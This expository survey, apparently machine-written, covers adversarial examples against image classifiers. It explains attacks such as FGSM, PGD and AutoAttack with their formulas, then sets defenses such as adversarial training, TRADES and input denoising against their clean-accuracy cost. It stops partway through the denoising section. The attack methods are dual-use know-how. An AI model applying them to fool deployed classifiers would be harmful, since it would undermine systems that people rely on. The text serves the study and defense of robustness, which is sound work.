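# Adversarial training, denoising and super-resolution as defenses against adversarial examples: their limits and their cost in clean accuracy

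## Adversarial examples, attackers and the two kinds of accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier of the time, had recognized correctly (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). A human viewer cannot tell the two pictures apart, but GoogLeNet went from 57.7% confidence in "panda" to 99.3% confidence in "gibbon", according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

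An attacker can also choose which wrong answer the network gives. This is called a targeted attack, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes a targeted attack that made SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network, classify a golden retriever as a "cabbage butterfly". The attack used a stock demonstration script, and the only significant edit was changing the target from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly".

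Researchers have proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, including adversarial training, denoising and super-resolution. Adversarial training trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Denoising treats the attacker's change as noise and tries to remove it before the image reaches the classifier, a step known as purification. Super-resolution uses a model to produce a higher-resolution version of the image, filling in plausible detail meant to replace the attacker's pattern. Each defense raises accuracy under some attacks. It remains unclear how much of that gain remains when the attacker knows the defense, and how many more ordinary photographs the defended classifier gets wrong. Both are reported as percentages, which mean little unless it is clear what the attacker knew and could change.

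### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each color value of each pixel, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable class. The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose correct class is y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

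Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry for each pixel value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value alone increases. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, also computes this one efficiently.

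Goodfellow and colleagues explained why changes too small to see can matter so much. If a classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε·m·n. The total effect grows with n, even though each change stays tiny. A typical ImageNet classifier reads about 150,000 values, and moving each of them by 1/255 of its range shifts the sum about as far as moving 590 of them from one end of the range to the other. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because the increases and decreases it causes cancel on average. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them to fail in the same way.

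The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A norm measures the size of a change by turning the list of changes to individual values, δ, into one number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). Image files commonly store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move a value of 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. That is about 3% of the range in either direction, and the attacker may change every value in the image at once. The panda example took a much smaller perturbation, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record.

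Most results in this field come from two collections of labeled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also has an l2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. CIFAR-10 scores under the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An attacker with the l2 budget could instead change a single value by half its range, which the l-infinity budget forbids.

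Neither norm models human vision well. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels looks almost the same to a person, but the change can exceed both budgets. Croce and colleagues argue that small-norm robustness is necessary for a reliable classifier, while accepting that it is not sufficient.

### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the attack that produced the gibbon. It takes one step:

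x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Against a simple linear classifier, no l-infinity perturbation of that size does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient is reliable only close to the starting point, so one long step can miss errors that lie within the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to be the best attack available.

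Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the long step with many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient there and moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. Then comes the projection: any value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the budget. The attack then computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats the procedure, often for dozens of steps. With Π for the projection, one round is

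xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and for simplicity start at the original value. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step takes it to 130 and the projection returns it to 128. Suppose that changes elsewhere in the image have by now made the gradient at this pixel negative. The next step then takes the value down to 126, a correction that FGSM has no chance to make. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

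Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their defense is based on this conjecture and trains a network to minimize the same loss that PGD maximizes.

The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error rather than starting from a fixed budget. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against their own classifier and then submits them to the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends trial images to the target and uses its outputs to decide what to try next.

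With so many attacks available, a researcher testing a new defense can easily pick one that happens to fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that stays the same if all the classifier's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that queries the classifier and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

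Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. In one extreme case, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Pang and colleagues, tested at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD but none under the other version. Its paper had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

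Gaps of this kind often come from gradient masking, in which a defense makes the attacker's gradients useless without making the classifier's decisions more robust. This can happen by accident, for example when a classifier gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. An attack that does not depend on that gradient can still find adversarial examples.

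### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole defended system, including its weights and any processing before classification, and so can compute exact gradients and design an attack against the particular defense, called an adaptive attack. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defense around it. This category matters most for denoising and super-resolution, which are separate components placed in front of a classifier that may well be public. A black-box attacker sees at most the system's outputs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, separate black-box attackers who can send test inputs to the system from those who can't. The latter depend on transfer, which they report succeeds anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of the time, depending on the models and the dataset.

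A defense can look strong or weak depending on which of these attackers it faced. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD at 8/255 and 64% against transferred examples. The contrast can be starker for image preprocessing. Kurakin and colleagues report that preprocessing defenses had failed against white-box attackers aware of them, yet a denoiser won the defense track of their 2017 competition, in a black-box setting. So a claim that a defense "keeps 80% accuracy under attack" means little without a description of the attacker, because the classifier may withstand a well-informed attacker or may not yet have been properly attacked.

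### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, also called standard, natural or benign accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten test photographs right, so its clean accuracy is 80%. If an attacker turns three of those eight correct answers into errors, five remain and robust accuracy is 50%. The two photographs the classifier already got wrong still count as errors, because a perturbation of size zero is within any budget and the attacker can submit them unchanged. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and equals it only if the attacker fails on all eight. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states this as an inequality in which the error rate under attack is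 never below the ordinary error rate.

The score under attack also depends on the denominator. Some papers include only the images that the classifier got right before the attack. The same classifier then scores five out of eight, or 62.5%, without being any more robust.

Robust accuracy should account for every perturbation within the budget, including those that no attack has found. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. Zhao warns that a failed attack may only mean that the search missed an adversarial example. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 defense at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, which is just under 8/255. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues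 then lowered it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts.

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct answer, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and occasionally the two almost meet. For one MNIST classifier trained with such proofs in mind, Croce and Hein list a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%, both at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. On harder datasets, certified accuracy is usually well below accuracy under attack.

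RobustBench reports upper bounds on robust accuracy. It assumes a white-box attacker, runs AutoAttack on every entry and invites outsiders to submit stronger, adaptive attacks. It also flags an entry as doubtful if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should not outperform attacks that do. Its entry rules exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that solve an optimization problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such features tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much real robustness. The rules also exclude many purifiers, such as denoisers that add fresh random noise to each image. Evidence for these purifiers therefore has to come from attacks chosen by their developers or critics.

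## The case for training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training produces an ordinary network with different weights. It adds no preprocessing or randomness, so an attacker who obtains the weights can compute exact gradients and run any attack. Supporters see this openness as the method's main strength. Adversarial training aims to move the classifier's decision boundary so that fewer adversarial examples exist, whereas a defense that hides gradients only makes them harder to find.

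Ordinary training fits a boundary between the training images of different classes. Under an l-infinity budget, every image an attacker could make from a training image lies in a small box around it. A boundary that separates the training images may still cut through many of these boxes, and adversarial training is meant to keep each whole box on the correct side. Mądry and colleagues argued that this takes a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network. Their smallest networks classified images accurately after ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, making the layers of an adversarially trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 43.7% to 45.8%.

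They also found that an adversarially trained MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters set every pixel below a certain brightness to zero, so small changes to dark pixels don't affect the rest of the network. The researchers then built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled this network on every test image, so these features alone were not enough to reproduce the trained network's robustness.

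### The objective and one training iteration

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on adversarial examples in 2014, using FGSM. Mądry and colleagues restated the idea as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E for the average over images x with correct classes y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image, whatever attack produced it. Mądry and colleagues considered this an advantage over defenses designed against particular attacks. In practice, training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, so robustness to every attack within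 the budget is no longer guaranteed and depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum.

Their CIFAR-10 recipe uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. In each iteration, the program takes a small batch of training images and runs PGD on every image while keeping the weights fixed. It then keeps the perturbed images fixed, computes the loss on them with their original labels, and takes one gradient descent step on the weights to lower that loss. Because PGD computed the perturbed images for the old weights, the program discards them and attacks the next batch from scratch.

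Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this computation in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network from image to scores. An ordinary training iteration takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes about two, because its backward pass computes gradients for the pixels only, so ten attack steps take 20. Their training loss, called TRADES, compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images and brings the total to 27, nine times the ordinary amount. By the same count, the seven-step recipe of Mądry and colleagues takes about 17, nearly six times the ordinary amount.

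### Why the weight update works, and where the theory is loose

The weight update treats the perturbed images as fixed training data. It isn't obvious that this is valid, because changing the weights changes both the loss on each perturbed image and which perturbation is worst, and the update doesn't account for the second effect.

Mądry and colleagues justified the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined as a maximum. By the theorem, if a single perturbation δ* is worse than all the others, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at x + δ* with δ* held fixed. This holds because a tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation only slightly, and a slight move around a maximum barely changes the loss.

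Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Many contain units called ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues regarded the kinks as harmless because training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD may also stop at a local maximum. The update then lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found but may leave a worse one elsewhere in the box.

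Ties are a more serious difficulty. Mądry and colleagues had claimed that the shortcut gives a direction of improvement even when several perturbations are equally bad. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher's *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* illustrates the mistake with a single weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θ·δ. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ gives the same loss of zero. If the trainer picks δ = 1, the loss is θ, so the trainer lowers θ below zero. The attacker can then switch to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss is now higher than before.

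Near-ties seem to be common in real networks, since the PGD restarts with tightly clustered final losses ended at perturbations that were far apart. Even so, the error in the theory has had little visible effect in practice. Latorre and colleagues devised a corrected update, which raised robustness on CIFAR-10 faster than the standard one early in training. But the standard update still worked better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs during training. They wrote that current theory could not explain why, so the case for the standard update rests mainly on experiments.

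Cevher also criticizes the choice of loss. Minimizing cross-entropy makes sense in training, but an attacker who maximizes it may miss perturbations that cause errors. Suppose one perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.12 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The loss is about 2.1, yet the classifier is still right, because no other class has more than 0.10. Another perturbation leaves the correct class at 0.45 and gives a single wrong class 0.55. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.8. PGD on the cross-entropy selects the first perturbation, so the network may train on the less dangerous of the two. Cevher and coauthors propose attacking each wrong class in turn, by maximizing the gap between its score and that of the correct class, and then training on the attack that produces the largest gap.

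### Why single-step training can fail suddenly

The shortcut also depends on the attack finding a perturbation close to the worst one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the weight update can otherwise be misleading, and notes that in practice people stop the attack early to save time. The extreme case is training on examples from FGSM, which takes only a single step.

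Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM examples perturbed by up to 8/255. It reached 90.3% accuracy on clean images and 95.1% on FGSM examples, but 0.0% on PGD examples.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Because FGSM always perturbs by the maximum allowed amount, the network trains on perturbations of only one size and can learn to classify those correctly while still failing on smaller ones. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a network that had failed in this way after training at 8/255. Its accuracy on FGSM examples stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The decision boundary had curved around the training examples, leaving a region of errors between the clean image and the maximum perturbation. FGSM jumps over this region, while PGD moves in small steps and can stop inside it.

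The change is abrupt, often taking less than one pass through the training data. In one run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the loss surface began to bend at around the 3,775th batch, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD had visibly separated by about the 3,825th. Clean accuracy usually doesn't signal the change beforehand. Once the pocket exists, training tends to make it worse, because FGSM now often produces images with a lower loss than the originals, so the network trains on easy examples labeled as attacks. Most single-step methods cannot recover from this.

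Because a single-step iteration takes much less compute, researchers have worked hard to prevent this collapse. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget can avoid it, as Teymourian and colleagues recount. Later methods added stronger noise, penalized sharp changes in the gradient, or varied the step size. Single-step training still gives up some robustness. *RobustBench* lists the network of Wong and colleagues at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), well below the best multi-step results.

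These remedies can also be fragile. N-FGSM, the method with stronger noise, avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10. But on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that it reached 74.86% clean accuracy and only 1.90% under AutoAttack, with an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255. Their own method, SORA, measures how much the gradient turns between the start and end of the attack step, and takes shorter steps when it turns a lot. This adds almost no computation, because training already computes both gradients. In the same setting, SORA reached 84.88% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its lead in robust accuracy was only three points, 18.56% against 15.52%. They used one configuration of each method throughout, which favors methods that need no tuning, but their search found no N-FGSM-style setting that did well on both PathMNIST and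 CIFAR-10.

### Has it survived independent attacks?

An FGSM-trained network appears robust until someone runs a stronger attack, and one could reasonably suspect the same of a PGD-trained network. The most important early check was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It examined nine defenses accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

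Four of the broken defenses had been reported as robust on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but their accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9%. These scores are for each defense alone, although two of the four papers had proposed combining the defense with adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, about what its developers had reported. The ninth defense was a form of adversarial training that needed less computation and generated most of its examples with single-step attacks. It had no masked gradients either, but it kept only 15% accuracy, at about half the budget.

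Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of gradient masking, including single-step attacks doing better than iterative ones and black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues shows neither. At 8/255, its accuracy fell from 56.1% against single-step FGSM to 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. It was also more accurate against transferred black-box examples than against white-box PGD.

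Adversarial training has a stronger record than the other defenses Athalye and colleagues tested, and attackers have had the weights of many adversarially trained networks to work with ever since. This record doesn't rule out a better attack in the future.

### TRADES: putting a price on robustness

The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only perturbed images, so it gives the trainer no direct control over clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two aims. Their method, TRADES, minimizes

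E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

where f(x) is the network's output for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image and rewards correct answers. The second measures how far an attacker can push the output away from the output on the clean image, and it ignores whether either is correct. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, and later papers usually call it β.) The algorithm is otherwise much like the earlier one, except that the attack increases disagreement between two outputs. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image itself the disagreement is at its lowest and its gradient is zero.

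The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the trainer is willing to give up for stability. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

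The first gains in robustness sacrifice relatively little clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only six. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

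With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues. With β = 1, TRADES was ahead on both, at 88.64% and 49.14%, so its gain in robustness did not come only from giving up clean accuracy. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the β = 6 model's robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, which suggests that even longer PGD runs would lower it little further. A version of the method also won a black-box competition at NeurIPS 2018, against about 2,000 submissions.

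The second term of the TRADES loss needs no label, so TRADES can also train on unlabeled images. Much of the later progress in adversarial training came from using more images.

### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images turned out to be too few for robust training. In 2021 several groups, including Gowal and colleagues, began training on large numbers of synthetic images from generative models. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used better diffusion models, and the more realistic images helped them reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, as Bartoldson and colleagues report. Peng and colleagues raised that to 71.07% the same year by changing the network's design. These gains did not come from giving up clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculates that *RobustBench*'s CIFAR-10 entries from 2023 averaged 93.16% on clean images.

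Bartoldson and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. They concluded that the network of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, scored about a point higher. They got their best result by scaling up both network and data. A 94-layer network trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another network, trained without real photographs, still reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

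When Bunzel surveyed *RobustBench* in 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry was a network of the same design with an addition called MeanSparse, which suppresses small fluctuations in a trained network's internal features. It scored 75.28%. None of the l-infinity entries for CIFAR-10 was newer than 2024.

| Result | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | PGD training, wide network | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
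| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 20-step PGD |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Smaller network, more synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Larger network, 500 million samples | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, in Bunzel, 2026 | Feature suppression added | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

All five rows use CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The first two rows use different attacks from the rest, so they are not strictly comparable. But the later rows use AutoAttack, which is usually the harder test, so the table probably understates the progress. Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and clean accuracy by about six, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial training always trades one for the other. An attacker can still defeat the best of these networks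 on about a quarter of the test images, and the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Adversarial training succeeded later on ImageNet, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues still listed the difficulty of training at that scale as a weakness of the method. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues compare four networks trained with three-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. ResNet-101, an older convolutional network with 44.5 million weights, reaches 71.0% accuracy on clean images and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, a transformer with 196.5 million weights, reaches 79.7% and 62.3%. Size explains only part of the difference, because Swin-L also had a longer training schedule and stronger data augmentation (more random alteration of the training images). The scores come from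 a sample of 1,000 images, so the accuracies under attack have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The ImageNet record in Bunzel's survey is 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, set by Swin-L with MeanSparse, which has 78.80% clean accuracy. All 30 entries averaged 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and the perturbation budget is half as large, so the lower robust scores alone are not enough to conclude that the method works less well on ImageNet.

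## The case for denoising the input

Adversarial training requires the ability to retrain the classifier and enough compute to attack every training image. A denoiser leaves the classifier unchanged, so the same denoiser can protect several networks, including ones that the user did not train and cannot modify.

A denoiser also requires few assumptions about the attack, whereas adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer ResNet. A network adversarially trained against l-infinity perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 19.2% under AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 1 and 4.8% under StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing their color. DiffPure, the paper's denoiser,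 kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks when placed in front of an ordinary classifier. Stronger attacks have since lowered DiffPure's scores, so these figures overstate its robustness, but they still show the appeal of a defense that doesn't need retraining for each new kind of attack.

The defended system computes f(g(x)), where x is the input image, g is the denoiser and f is the classifier. The denoiser has to remove enough of the perturbation and keep enough of the image for f to classify it correctly. Denoisers differ mainly in which details they discard.

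### Compression, smoothing and wavelets

The simplest denoisers discard fine, faint detail, which may include the perturbation. JPEG compression, for example, divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for finer patterns. If a perturbation changes a pattern's strength by much less than a rounding step, rounding will often remove the change.

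Rounding can also make a perturbation larger. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression and a cruder method that rounds each color value to one of eight levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, 112 and 120 both become 109. But 128 becomes 146, so an attacker who adds 8 to 120 changes the rounded value by about 36.

Guo and colleagues had more success with total variance minimization, which rebuilds the image from a random half of its pixels. It solves

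min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where x is the input, z is the rebuilt image, and M keeps the selected pixels and ignores the others. The first term keeps z close to the selected pixels. The second, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and λ sets how heavily it counts (0.03 in their experiments).

Suppose four neighboring pixels all have the value 120, and an attacker changes them to 128, 112, 128 and 112. This raises their total variation from 0 to 48, so flattening them again greatly lowers the second term. An edge where the values rise from 50 to 200 adds 150 whether the rise is sudden or gradual, so blurring it doesn't lower the term. The method therefore tends to remove small, rapid fluctuations while preserving the outlines of objects.

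Guo and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, which gets about 76% of clean images right. The attackers knew the classifier but not the transformation, and perturbed images by about 6% of their l2 norm. Without a defense, most attacks succeeded nearly every time. Applying total variance minimization to the images, without changing the classifier, raised accuracy to between 30% and 40%.

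Retraining the classifier on smoothed images helped further, but it loses some of the convenience of a separate module. The retrained network scored 66.3% on clean images, and between 31.4% (FGSM) and 48.4% (C&W) against attacks that targeted it but did not account for the smoothing. JPEG compression was a weak defense in this setting. A network trained on single-step adversarial examples scored 69.2% against FGSM but only 1.8% against DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step toward the nearest decision boundary. Total variance minimization scored 44.7% against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favors their defenses, since the attackers did not know about the transformation.

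They also saw the method's randomness and the difficulty of differentiating it as strengths, because they deprive attackers of exact gradients. That is close to the definition of gradient masking, so these scores are little evidence of how well the method works against an attacker who knows the defense. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method is also slow, because it solves an optimization problem for every image.

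Wavelet shrinkage separates small variations from large ones more directly. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as averages and differences at several scales. In its simplest form, it replaces two neighboring values a and b with their average, (a + b)/2, and half their difference, (a − b)/2, then repeats the step on the averages to capture coarser detail. Soft thresholding moves every difference w toward zero by a fixed amount λ, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that:

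S(w) = sign(w) · max(|w| − λ, 0)

Reversing the transform then gives the denoised image.

If two neighboring pixels both have the value 120 and an attacker changes them to 128 and 112, their average is still 120 and their half-difference is 8. A threshold of 10 sets the half-difference to zero, so both pixels return to 120. At an edge between 200 and 50, the half-difference is 75. Thresholding shrinks it to 65, so the pixels become 190 and 60 and the edge loses some contrast. If the attacker changes this edge to 192 and 58, the denoised values are 182 and 68. Each is still 8 away from its value in the denoised clean image, so denoising has removed none of the perturbation. Thresholding also fails to remove an even brightening of a whole region, because the brightening changes the averages and leaves most of the differences unchanged.

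Statisticians developed wavelet shrinkage in the 1990s to remove random noise. A standard threshold is σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of coefficients, because random noise seldom produces a coefficient above that level. An attacker, however, can concentrate the perturbation where thresholding doesn't remove it. Some defenders therefore combine wavelet denoising with super-resolution, which the next section covers.

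### Comparing features instead of pixels

A trained denoiser can learn what perturbations look like instead of following a fixed rule. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained such networks on ImageNet pictures to protect a classifier called Inception v3. They began by minimizing the pixel difference between the clean image x and the denoised image x̂:

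L = ‖x − x̂‖₁

The denoiser that removed more of the pixel error was the worse defense. On images perturbed by up to 16/255, it reduced the error from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser reduced the error only to 0.036 but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

Liao and colleagues measured, at each layer, how far the classifier's features for the denoised image were from those for the clean image. The small perturbation left by the denoiser grew through the network, and by the top layer the features were almost as far off as they were without denoising. A pixel loss treats all errors of the same size alike, although the classifier is far more sensitive to some than to others.

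They therefore changed the loss to compare features:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l(x) is the output of the classifier's layer l. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through the classifier to the denoiser. The denoiser thus learns to correct the errors that the classifier would amplify. Training needs pairs of clean and attacked images but no labels. Liao and colleagues preferred a version that compares the class scores before the classifier converts them into probabilities.

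| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack on Inception v3 | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser with pixel loss | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser with class-score loss | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial training on single-step examples | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

All the attacks are mixtures of FGSM and a four-step version of it, on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Liao and colleagues built the examples for the transferred attack against a different network, Inception v4.

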